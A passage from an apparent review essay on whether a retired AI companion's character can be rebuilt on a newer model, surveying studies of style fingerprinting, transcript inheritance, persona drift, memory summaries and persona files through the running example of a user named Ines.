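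The test may also be too strict for reconstruction. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on computer code for just 42 steps, and the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages in more than half of trials. A model trained on someone's chat log would probably fail too, even if it closely resembled the original. The distance is more useful here than the pass-or-fail result, because it can show whether adaptation moved the candidate closer to the original.

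### Why a match in style is not a match in decisions

Sun and colleagues also removed the punctuation from every reply and put the words in random order. A classifier trained on these scrambled replies still identified the correct model 88.9% of the time. Because "Wait, don't send it" and "Send it, don't wait" contain the same words, scrambling can make a model's advice unreadable, but a program can still recognise the model.

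Some of the signal comes from content. When another model reduced each reply to a one-paragraph summary, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still far above the 20% expected by chance. But much of the remaining accuracy may come from how detailed the replies were, since Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT as thorough and Claude as concise.

Training can copy style very well. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above guessing. The experiment did not measure whether the two models made the same choices.

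Other evidence suggests that similarity in text and similarity in behaviour are only loosely connected. When Gao and colleagues compared different versions of the same models on programming problems, differences in the text accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. In the interview study, giving GPT-5 the transcripts raised its success at identifying people's personality types within two guesses from 33% to 54%, but did not help it predict their decisions. Su and colleagues had another model examine the errors, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. A chat log may do better than an interview because it can contain actual decisions, but only the kinds that came up in the conversations.

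### Situations recorded before retirement

The most direct way to test decisions is to record them while the old model is still available. The tester writes a set of situations, runs each one several times, and saves the replies. The tester later gives the candidate model the same situations under the same instructions. *Alteron* (2026) does this for programs that sort text into categories by storing each version's answers to a fixed test set and comparing later versions with them. In a pilot with three successive updates, it flagged 16 unwanted changes in 81 comparisons.

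*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared a retired Llama 3.3 70B service with the replacement its provider had named, on 50 items that each model had to approve or decline. The most common decision changed on 19 items, 18 of them from approve to decline, and the approval rate fell from 46% to 12%. The sample is small, and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but random variation would not usually produce such one-sided changes.

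A test battery should have the model make choices rather than state principles, because Kang and colleagues found that models with the same stated commitment to the rules acted differently under pressure. It should also include several versions of each situation. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) gave eight models forced choices between competing values at temperature zero. When Lee repeated the same prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice in 91.7–98.6% of cases. Lee also had each model write five versions of a dilemma from the same specification, and all five choices matched in only 57.4–69.2% of cases. Part of that drop arises because five answers had to agree instead of two. A model that picked the same option 92% of the time would give five matching answers only 66% of the time. Even so, testing only one version of each dilemma could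 be misleading.

Someone also has to decide what counts as agreement between open-ended replies. Many testers use another language model as the judge, which adds its own variation. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge scored answers drawn from identical material at 0.49 and 0.41. The tester can check for this variation by having the judge grade some replies twice, without showing it which model wrote them.

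### Asking people who knew the model

Former users may notice things that no program measures. In a blind comparison, a user sees two replies to the same message in random order, without model names, and guesses which one the old model wrote. The names are hidden because people who miss a model may dislike anything they know to be its replacement.

In a test of 20 pairs, a user who is guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for saying that a user can tell the models apart. But with so few pairs, a user who can pick the original 70% of the time will reach that threshold in only about 42% of tests, so failing to reach it doesn't show that the models are alike.

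Ines may also recognise the old replies from her own log. Replies she has never seen would solve this problem, but only if someone saved them before the shutdown. Otherwise she can only rate the candidate against her memory. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) used similar ratings to check whether a character survived a move between models. Reviewers who did not know which model had written a reply graded it from A to E for reasonableness, tone and continuity of persona. A high grade would show that the character still seemed right, but none of these scales measures whether it would make the same decision in a crisis.

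### How much of the gap has closed

Agreement scores are easier to interpret on a scale that runs from the unadapted recipient to the original itself. Suppose the original agrees with itself on 80% of items, the unadapted recipient agrees with it on 60%, and the candidate agrees on 74%. The share of the gap that the candidate has closed is

(74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 70%.

This figure is imprecise with only 100 items. The 95% interval around the candidate's 74% runs from about 65% to 83%, so the share closed could range from 27% to 113%, even if the other two figures were exact. With 1,000 items, that range narrows to 56% to 84%.

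An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose 80 of the 100 items are everyday questions and 20 concern someone in distress, and the 80% and 60% figures apply to both groups. The candidate could agree with the original on 80% of the everyday items and 50% of the distress items, which still averages 74%. It would have closed the whole gap on everyday questions but agreed with the original less often on distress than the unadapted model did. Testers should therefore calculate the share of the gap closed separately for each kind of situation.

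A candidate can score above 100% by being too predictable. In the opening example, the original advised waiting 80% of the time and agreed with itself 68% of the time. A candidate that always advised waiting would agree with the original 80% of the time, so it would appear to outperform a perfect copy. Measuring the candidate's agreement with itself would reveal the problem, since it would be 100% instead of 68%.

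The 70% figure applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 3 always kept the small test examples embedded in Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 always deleted them, and Haiku 4.5 always kept them. A test built from a log without Python code would have missed both changes.

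## Giving a new model the old transcripts to read

The simplest way to use a log is to put old conversations in a new model's context and carry on talking. This requires no training, and anyone with a saved chat can try it. ChatGPT does something similar when a user continues an old GPT-4o conversation on a newer model.

### Old replies as examples

Most text continues in the way it began, and language models learn this in training. If a context contains forty short, dry replies, the model is more likely to write another. The old replies act as examples, and the model imitates them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Choi and colleagues trace the idea to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

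Suppose a new model opens with a paragraph of sympathy nine times out of ten when given only Ines's message about her fourth draft. If several months of the old model's replies come before the message, that opening may become rare. The change lasts only while those replies are in the context, so the new model will go back to opening with sympathy if Ines starts a new chat without them.

Attitudes can carry over as well as tone. One experiment in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) varied the conversation before a fixed question. A Llama 3.1 model tended to repeat the behaviour in the earlier reply, more strongly for refusals and flattery than for false statements.

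The content of the old replies matters, not just their length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with neutral text and replayed the same user messages. Later scores moved by 0.22 on one group of tasks and by 0.13 in the opposite direction on coding tasks. In a comparison of 264 conversations, the effect was nearly the same when the neutral text was the same length as the original replies.

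How the transcript is entered may matter too. A developer using an API can enter the old replies as the new model's own turns, so that it continues as if it had written them. Someone using an app usually has to paste the conversation into a single message. Experiments on model swaps mostly use the first method, so their results may overstate the effect of pasting a transcript.

### How much of a log fits

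A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with windows of 131,000 to one million tokens. The dialogues ran to more than 100 exchanges, and each model's longest took up between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, so the smallest window would hold only one or two conversations of that length.

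If Ines and her old model exchanged 30 messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each, a year of their messages would come to about 1.1 million tokens. That is more than eight times the smallest window and slightly too much for the largest. The program also has to resend the whole transcript with every new message, which raises the cost. At $2 per million input tokens, the price *Contagious Fingerprints* lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 100,000-token transcript adds about 20 cents to each message, before any discount for repeated text.

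Someone therefore has to choose which conversations to include, and software often chooses by age. Choi and colleagues' program kept at most 120,000 tokens of history and removed the oldest sessions first. With Ines's log, that rule would keep roughly the last 40 days and remove the beginning of the quarrel.

### Habits that pass from one model to another

Choi and colleagues' *New Model, Old Habits* contains the most detailed measurements of what a recipient picks up from a history. They studied agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a search engine. Each task ran over several sessions, and later sessions depended on earlier ones. In Web Shopping, the agent bought six compatible products on a single budget, one per session. In Travel Planning, it added one traveller at a time to a shared trip, with requests such as joining another traveller's dinner. In Web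 Search, it answered a series of smaller questions that led up to a difficult one.

The study used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B. One model started each series of sessions, and the other took over after about 25%, 50% or 75% of them. The second model's context contained the earlier requests, actions, results and reasoning. For comparison, each model also completed every series alone.

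To see whether the recipient's habits had changed, Choi and colleagues measured features of its work, such as the number of words in its search queries. Let v_X be the source's average when it works from its own history, v_Y the recipient's average when it does the same, and v_XtoY the recipient's average after it inherits the source's history. The shift ratio is

(v_XtoY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

A ratio of 0 means the recipient has not changed, and 1 means it matches the source. Suppose the source writes 12 words per query and the recipient normally writes 4. If the recipient writes 10 after inheriting the source's history, the ratio is (10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.75. A ratio above 1 means the recipient has changed so much that it overshoots the source, and a negative ratio means it has moved away from the source.

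In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 3.82 words per query with its own history, and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 8.18. With the larger model's history, Qwen3.5-4B averaged about 7.9 words, closing 94% of the gap. Reasoning habits also shifted. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned checking its work more often than the smaller model, but it lost 99% of that difference when it inherited the smaller model's history.

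Some features did not follow the pattern. In Travel Planning, Gemma's longest stretches of reasoning were much shorter than Qwen3.5-27B's. When Qwen3.5-27B was given Gemma's history, its longest stretches became even longer, with a ratio of −1.79.

### Removing the reasoning or summarising the history

Choi and colleagues repeated the swaps with edited histories. In one version, they deleted the source's reasoning but kept its actions, results and final answers. In another, Qwen3.5-27B summarised each session, and the recipient read the summaries along with the original requests. The table shows the shift ratios for the number of words per shopping query.

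| Recipient | Source of the history | Raw history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek | 0.97 | 0.61 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Raw history closed most of the gap between each recipient's behaviour and the source's, while summaries closed less than half of it. A summary can record that an agent bought a lamp that fitted the desk, but it may omit the wording of the search that found the lamp, leaving the recipient without an example to imitate.

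The raw history also helped a weaker model succeed. With its own history, Qwen3.5-4B completed about 12% of the remaining tasks, averaged over the three environments. It completed 28.6% with Qwen3.5-27B's raw history, 12.5% when that history had no reasoning, and 14.7% with summaries. Qwen3.5-27B completed about 43% by itself, so the raw history closed just over half of the gap between the two models. Most of the improvement came from shopping, where the smaller model's score rose from 12.9% to 47.5%, compared with a rise from 9.4% to 12.3% in Web Search.

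The recipient may instead have done better because it inherited correct purchases, which made the later ones easier. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. The shopping score still rose by 23.5 points, although only 45 of the 150 tasks met this condition. The histories could still have differed in other useful information, so the comparison does not prove that imitation caused the improvement.

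These results come from agents that shop, plan and search, and the researchers did not measure warmth, humour or advice. Claude Fable 5.1 helped propose the features, and the researchers mostly kept those on which the two Qwen models clearly differed. They ran each condition once and left out closed models, whose makers do not release the full reasoning.

Exported logs from recent closed models usually lack that reasoning too. They therefore resemble the history with reasoning removed, where the table's ratios range from 0.32 to 0.76. A log from an older chat model that wrote no reasoning before replying would not have this gap.

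### Copying a style in conversation

Zailong Tian's *Contagious Fingerprints* provides evidence from ordinary chat. Tian was studying companies that resell access to an expensive model and secretly switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. In his experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four messages, and another model answered the rest. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing then scored how likely each new reply was to come from the earlier model.

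The handover raised this score by an average of 6.52 logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 6.52 multiplies the odds by about 680. For example, it would raise the classifier's estimate that a reply came from Sonnet from 0.1% to about 40%.

The imitation was often incomplete. At a setting meant to reject 5% of Sonnet's own replies, the classifier rejected 97% of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation and 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's maker, the rejection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

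Tian then changed the wording of the old replies while keeping their content. The shift, originally 6.52 logits, shrank by 2.73 when GPT-6 Luna paraphrased the replies and by 4.33 when Qwen2.5-7B did, leaving roughly 3.8 and 2.2. In another test, he had the replies rewritten in the style of a third model. The recipient's new replies then moved towards that third model by 1.96 logits, or by 1.14 under a stricter check for lost content. This is good evidence that the recipient was imitating the style of the text it was given.

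Direct copying explains little of the effect. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the history, and masking them did not change the shift. Removing headings, bullet points and similar formatting, however, eliminated 63% of the shift when a cheaper model from the same company took over, and 23% for models running locally. A user who strips formatting from old chats before pasting them may therefore remove some of the style they hope to recover.

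The effect also depends on which model reads the transcript. When Tian reversed the experiment and had closed models continue a local model's conversation, Sonnet moved by 3.98 logits and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 0.21. Local models moved by 6.8 to 12.9. A person who wants an old companion's voice may therefore get closer to it with an open model than with a more capable closed one.

Most of these conversations used messages that another model had written in advance. When Tian used messages from real users instead, the shift was similar for two pairs of local models, but for two other pairs it fell from 8.41 to 4.37 and from 8.06 to 2.35.

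### When the old history makes the new model worse

A retired model is often less capable than its replacement, and the new model may copy the old one's weaknesses. In Choi and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B completed about 43% of tasks without any inherited history, but only 23.7% after inheriting Qwen3.5-4B's raw history. With summaries, it completed 29.9%. If the goal is to recover the old model's habits, the shorter and less careful searches count as a successful reconstruction, even though the results are worse.

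*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in closed models. The researchers used 500 real software problems and switched models partway through each attempt, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The edited files always stayed in place, so the researchers could remove the record of the earlier model's work without losing the work itself.

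The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and stronger model each combination recovered. A score of 0% means the combination did as well as the weaker model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger one.

| Model that takes over | Full history, Claude | History removed, Claude | Full history, GPT | History removed, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
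| Weaker model | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

Ganz and colleagues found that a predecessor's transcript helped a weaker model but hurt a stronger one. This suggests that someone replacing an old coding assistant should keep the files and leave out the transcript, unless the old assistant was the better programmer. The experiment measured whether the code worked and what it cost, so it provides no evidence about tone or character. They ran each attempt only once.

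The disadvantage for stronger models depends on the task. In a separate test, the user revealed the requirements gradually over a conversation, and the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the gap with the full history. The task was incomplete until the last requirement arrived, so the stronger model was the first to receive the complete task.

Changing models even once can affect an ordinary conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested conversations in which a different model wrote only the final reply. On one of its two tests, which measured instruction following, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 13. About 70% of the variation across both tests depended on how strongly the earlier model tended to influence others and how easily the later model was influenced. Results from one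 pair of models may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

### A transcript without its instructions

A saved transcript may leave out a system prompt that gave the old model its name and character. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested what happens when the conversation is kept without those instructions.

The study began with a fault in a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's persona instructions when a session started but left them out when it resumed, although the conversation history remained. After some automated check-in messages, the agent began to treat Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user.

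Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model. None of 20 sessions failed when the instructions were present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when they were present only on the first. Each failed session had at least one of three errors: the agent sent an automated code to the user, failed to recognise the chat channel, or treated Paul as a separate person. One check-in message was enough to trigger the problem, and adding more did not make it more common.

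Some agents without the instructions returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them, but most did not return to the persona. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of these 18 agents answered as Paul. Four answered as Claude and described Paul as a name or role, and 13 answered simply as Claude. All 17 agents with the instructions answered as Paul, though they also mentioned the underlying model. Fraile Navarro developed these categories after the original ones proved ambiguous. Under the original scoring, the counts were 0 of 18 without the instructions and 15 of 17 with them.

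The problem could also stay hidden until someone asked the agents who they were. In another test, the user's message did not address Paul by name, and all ten agents replied normally. When asked, all ten identified themselves as Claude.

The history was sometimes enough to preserve the persona without the instructions. When the last exchange before the instructions disappeared was a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul's identity, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The automated messages contained little about Paul and may have given the model no persona to continue. Restoring the instructions also worked in all ten sessions.

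This study changed the instructions but not the model, so it cannot show how a different model would behave with Paul's transcript. It also covers only one model in one piece of software. But it shows that even the model that played a character can fail to stay in character when given a long record of it. A new product adds another difficulty because its system prompt may give the assistant a different name.

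### How long the effect lasts

Adding the persona instructions again does not permanently solve the problem. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. The instructions stayed in the context throughout, and every dialogue fitted well within the model's context window. The replies still became less like the characters and more like the replies the same models gave with no character assigned.

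To measure the change, the researchers looked for words and word combinations that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one. They found about 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogues than at the start. The patterns faded faster when users asked for help with things like recipes and travel plans than when they asked the character about itself. Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest lost some of them.

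At first, models with a persona were more likely than the plain models to answer harmful requests, but by the end they refused them about as often. A recipient that starts out convincing can therefore return to its own trained behaviour on serious matters. The study used invented dialogues and relied mostly on another model to judge the replies, so a real companion's persona may fade at a different rate.

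Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the original description has less influence as the conversation grows. In-context learning may be another reason. A reply about shortbread shows less of Gaston's character than a reply about hunting, and each such reply becomes an example for the next. If Ines begins with 100 exchanges from her old model and adds 100 with the new one, half the examples in the context will come from the new model.

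How quickly a borrowed style fades is uncertain. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports a shift of 6.24 logits six turns after the handover, almost as large as at the start. But its appendix describes the shift as decaying within one or two turns, while staying above zero up to the twelfth turn of the conversation. When the user moved to an unrelated task, the measured effect was only 1.48 logits, and it was weak for most of the local models.

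The habits in Choi and colleagues' study lasted across sessions while the raw history remained available. In Web Search, the software replaced earlier text with a summary whenever the context grew too long, and most of the recipients' habits then moved back towards their usual behaviour. A user may not notice when an app does this, because the new model could still know about Ines's brother from the summary after its tone has started to change.

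Raw transcripts can restore facts that fit in the context, attitudes that appear repeatedly in similar situations, and much of the old manner, at least for the first several replies. If the old model often told Ines to wait before sending angry messages, the new model has many examples to follow when she writes another. Her plan to cut off her brother is less like those examples, so the new model's own training has more influence on its answer.

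Ines could start each new chat from the same selection of old conversations, which would keep the new model's replies from accumulating. Whether that preserves a companion's character for months was not tested in any experiment here. She could check by asking the same held-out questions at the first, twentieth and hundredth exchange. Testing only at the first exchange would measure the new model when the old replies influence it most.

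## Carrying a character over in summaries, notes and retrieved memories

A year of Ines's conversations is about 1.1 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. Software can instead store the log outside the context and give the new model a small part of it with each message. It can select original passages, write shorter notes about them, or do both.

### How a log becomes a memory store

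Retrieval starts by cutting the log into chunks, often a few messages long. A separate program, the embedding model, converts each chunk into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Ines sends a message, the embedding model converts that too, and the software compares the message's vector q with each stored vector d. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

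similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software copies the highest-scoring chunks into the context, and the new model reads them before it replies.

Ines's log would produce about 2,200 chunks of 500 tokens each. A program that retrieves eight chunks gives the new model 4,000 tokens, or less than 0.4% of the log. These chunks contain the old model's exact words, so the new model can imitate them as it would a pasted transcript, but it has far fewer examples.

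The search also tends to return passages on the same subject as the new message. When Ines writes that she plans to cut her brother off, the search will probably return passages about her brother. A conversation about her job, in which the old model talked her out of resigning in anger, may be better evidence of how it would have answered. She wanted the same thing both times, but the conversations share few words or topics. A developer could have a language model describe the situation first ("wants approval for a drastic step") and search for that description as well.

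A language model makes notes by reading the log in stretches and writing a shorter text, which typically contains facts about the user, a list of events and a description of the assistant's character. These notes are external state. The product can put the character description at the start of every conversation and add the other notes when they seem relevant. Users of AI companions have also developed their own ways of recovering a character, which Lee and colleagues (2026) studied partly through more than 41,000 posts and comments on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI.

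### What a summary keeps and loses

Suppose that on the evening after her fourth draft, Ines admits she has started a fifth. The old model offers her even odds on a sixth by Thursday. She then writes that her mother is in hospital and that her brother knew for a week without telling her. The model stops joking and asks how her mother is. Ines asks for a text message that will hurt her brother as much as he has hurt her. The model declines but offers to help her ask him why he didn't call.

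A language model might condense this to "Ines is writing to her brother (fifth draft). Their mother is in hospital and he did not tell her. The assistant is warm and direct, and teases gently." This summary is accurate about the people, events and tone, but it leaves out when the model teased, what made it stop and what it refused to do. A new model could follow this note and still joke about the hospital or write the cruel message.

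A longer note could include those details, but its writer would have to infer rules from single events, and several rules would fit each event. The old model may have stopped joking because someone was ill, because Ines was upset, or because the conversation had turned to her mother. If illness was the reason, the model might have kept teasing Ines on the day she lost her job. Its refusal could have applied to all cruel messages or only to one that would undo months of work on the letter. If the note gives only one rule, its reader can't tell that the log supports the others equally well.

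Keeping some of the evidence in the note would help. An entry might read: "Ines wants approval for a hasty step. Advised delay in 19 of 20 cases; agreed once, when an offer expired that night." The count shows how consistent the habit was, and the exception shows one of its limits. The entry could also quote two of the old replies, because Choi and colleagues found that summaries passed on much less of an agent's behaviour than the raw history did.

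### How accurately software can profile a speaker

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can work out a person's character, rather than a model's, from a long conversation history. The researchers released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages in all, over periods of up to 120 days. Three AI systems read each person's full history and wrote a profile of what the person had stated and a persona describing how they think, feel and decide. The researchers compared these with reference files that models had drafted and people had audited.

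All three systems reconstructed the personas equally well, with an F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's entries that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct entries that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, a system that found 80 of 100 correct entries and added 45 wrong ones would score 0.71. Behnam and colleagues found that the systems tended to add things, inferring more about people than they had revealed. In one example, a reply based on a mistaken line in the persona congratulates a user on a job the user was unsure about.

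An invented trait could do more harm than a missing one in a file meant to restore a companion. If the file leaves out the old model's dry humour, the new model uses its own manner, but if the file includes a false claim that the old model disliked Ines's brother, the new model may act on it in every conversation about him. Behnam and colleagues guarded against this in their reference profiles by discarding more than a third of the claims their software proposed and linking each remaining claim to the messages behind it. Someone condensing a companion's log can do the same.

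Ten people are a small sample, and two of them sent or received 73% of the messages. A chat model might be easier to profile than a person because its habits are more repetitive, or harder because hidden instructions may have produced some of its apparent character.

### Which facts survive a change of model

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured how well facts survive when one model uses memories that another wrote. They created 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote memories of the histories, then answered questions from their own memories and from the other's.

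The study compared four formats: the full history, retrieval of eight chunks for each question, free-text notes, and a fixed schema. For the notes, the writing model decided what to include and how to phrase it. For the schema, the model filled in a form with set fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Memory format | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
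|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Free-text notes by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Free-text notes by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-schema records by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-schema records by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

Fixed-schema records worked equally well whichever model wrote them. With free-text notes, scores depended more on which model wrote the notes than on which one read them. Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and much less with Llama's.

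Goyal and Ray express the effect of a swap as retained performance:

(accuracy with inherited notes − chance) / (accuracy with own notes − chance).

Chance performance was effectively zero, so Qwen retained about 72% of its performance when it switched to Llama's notes (33.9 / 47.2). Llama reached about 126% of its own performance with Qwen's notes. The researchers had predicted that swapping notes would lower scores by more than five points on average, but Llama's gain cancelled Qwen's loss.

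Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' total shortfall to the stage when the models wrote them. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting notes in the new reader's style didn't help, although Goyal and Ray tested this only partially.

Inherited notes can therefore help or hurt a new model, depending on how many facts its predecessor kept when writing them. If the log survives, it is better to have the most capable model available write new notes. Without the log, little may be recoverable. When Goyal and Ray had a model improve inherited notes without the original history, accuracy never reached 90% of what newly written notes would have given. With the history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama failed on all 48 because it hit its output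 limit before finishing.

A system can also fail to retrieve facts that are still stored. The basic search in this study found the necessary passage only about 60% of the time, though a more sophisticated one would probably do better. Goyal and Ray also replaced the embedding model with a newer version. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when they re-embedded every chunk, but only to 47.5% when they re-embedded half. The two versions produce vectors of the same length, so the software compared them without reporting an error, even though their values have different meanings. A user might conclude that a companion had forgotten events from last spring when the search had failed to find them.

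Goyal and Ray tested fixed-schema records under favourable conditions, because they based the schema on the fields of their artificial histories and so it had a place for every fact they asked about. A schema for Ines's log could hold her brother's name and the number of drafts, but someone would have to think of a field for "what makes the model stop joking" before the software could fill it in, and the value would still be an interpretation. The study tested only factual recall, so even a perfect score would not show that the new model had taken on the old one's character.

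### The argument that external state is enough

Zhao and Zhao, who treat the language model as a replaceable part, make a strong case for keeping an agent's identity outside it. They write the lasting agent as

P = (I, M, B),

where I is its identity record, M its memory and unfinished work, and B its body, meaning its code, instructions, tools and policies.

Their argument begins by distinguishing an agent at a single moment from its history. At any moment, the model largely determines what the agent can do. Over several years, a personal agent may move to a new computer, chat app and model while keeping the same commitments and half-finished tasks, and its user may reasonably keep treating it as the same agent. If changing the model ended the agent's existence, every routine upgrade would create a new agent with the old one's memories.

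They also argue that behaviour is a poor test of identity. If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies can give the same answers, so only a record of where each copy came from and who approved it can show which is the authorised successor. Conversely, a new model may change an agent's wording and competence without breaking that record.

Zhao and Zhao tested the idea by moving an agent from Codex to another system, Muse, and back five times under supervision. Each time, the agent's identity record, memories and unfinished task arrived intact, and the agent completed the task. After returning to Codex, it recalled both a marker stored before the move and one stored on Muse.

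Other evidence shows that memory affects how a model answers as well as what it knows. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of memory systems for agents, gave a model the five most relevant stored memories of a user and asked questions whose answers depended on that user's persona. Across 50 users and 10,000 answers, every memory system tested beat having no memory on a combined score for speech habits, consistency with the persona and justification of actions. The differences between the memory systems were small.

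This is a good account of how to keep an agent going if someone built it that way from the start. An ordinary chat user has to reconstruct I and M from a log and usually never had B, which includes the product's hidden instructions. Zhao and Zhao's position would also allow Ines to call the new system the same companion, but it does not settle whether that companion will still refuse to write the cruel message, which depends on what the new model does with the file.

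### The same persona and memories on three models

Kang and colleagues tested this in a compliance experiment by giving identical files to Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM. The persona consisted of four principles, including "Pressure is a signal, not a command." One of the three memories described checking a policy after a colleague said that everyone skipped a review. The dilemmas covered 12 regulated fields, and some added urgency, a manager's demand or an argument that the rule did not apply.

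Each model ran under four conditions: with the files, with the same files in a fresh session, without the files, and with an extra instruction about the change of model. With three models, 96 dilemmas and five repeats, this made 5,760 runs. The instructions always included the rules of each field, so removing the files removed only the character and its history.

| Pair of models with identical files | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
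|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

The largest gap, 3.3 points, is about 16 of the 480 runs in each condition. The researchers did not correct for comparing three pairs, and with a simple correction the two larger gaps would probably not be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that changing the model changed compliance.

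The evidence is stronger that the files affected the models differently. Gemma's compliance rose by 5.8 points (interval 3.3 to 8.7), while the changes for DeepSeek (1.2 points) and GLM (−0.2) were not distinguishable from zero. Gemma went from complying least often of the three without the files to complying most often with them. The gap between the highest and lowest model was about 2.8 points without the files and 3.3 with them, so giving all three the same character did not bring their behaviour closer together.

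Gemma benefited most, by 10 points, when someone argued that a rule did not apply. Kang and colleagues suggest that the stored memories of resisting pressure may have helped, since one describes a similar situation. This result comes from a small subset of the runs and may not replicate. If it does, it would favour notes that describe particular episodes over notes that list qualities, at least for models that respond to such notes.

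The models' stated commitment to the rules did not reflect these differences. It scored at least four out of five in every run, even without the files, and averaged between 4.90 and 4.98 with them. A more specific question might have distinguished the models, but the researchers did not try one. A model whose persona file describes it as honest and unwilling to flatter will probably confirm this when asked. Its answer shows that it has read the file, much as recalling a stored marker shows that a memory has loaded.

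Kang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction about the transition. They told the models that the infrastructure had recently been updated and that the agent's "identity, values, and accumulated experience remain unchanged," and asked them to return to the documented identity if they noticed any drift. Compliance changed by 1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek. None of these changes was significant. Similar sentences in a companion's file may reassure its user, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to change the new model's decisions.

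The researchers wrote the persona and memories themselves and gave the same text to every model. A real companion's notes might instead have built up over a year of conversations, with the retired model choosing what to record and how to word it. Goyal and Ray's results show that such notes can help one successor and hurt another. The dilemmas were also multiple-choice and concerned workplace rules, so they provide no direct evidence about tenderness, teasing or advice on a family quarrel.

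### Losing a character without changing the model

An AI companion can lose its character even when the model stays the same. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tested four models in 2,008 artificial conversations with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three kinds of memory. They used a 102-item questionnaire and judgements of individual replies to measure whether each model kept its assigned role, boundaries, values and style. They also asked 110 questions about how the conversations had developed.

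Venkit and colleagues found that no combination of model and settings reliably preserved both the persona and the history. The models answered 44.4% of the questions about the conversations correctly. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model's questionnaire answers could also differ from its behaviour in conversation, and the results depended on which evaluator scored them.

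If a new model seems like the old companion for a week and then changes, the replacement may not be the cause, because the original might also have drifted under the same conditions. A fair test would run a model that has not been replaced, with a similar persona, for the same number of messages and compare how much each changes.

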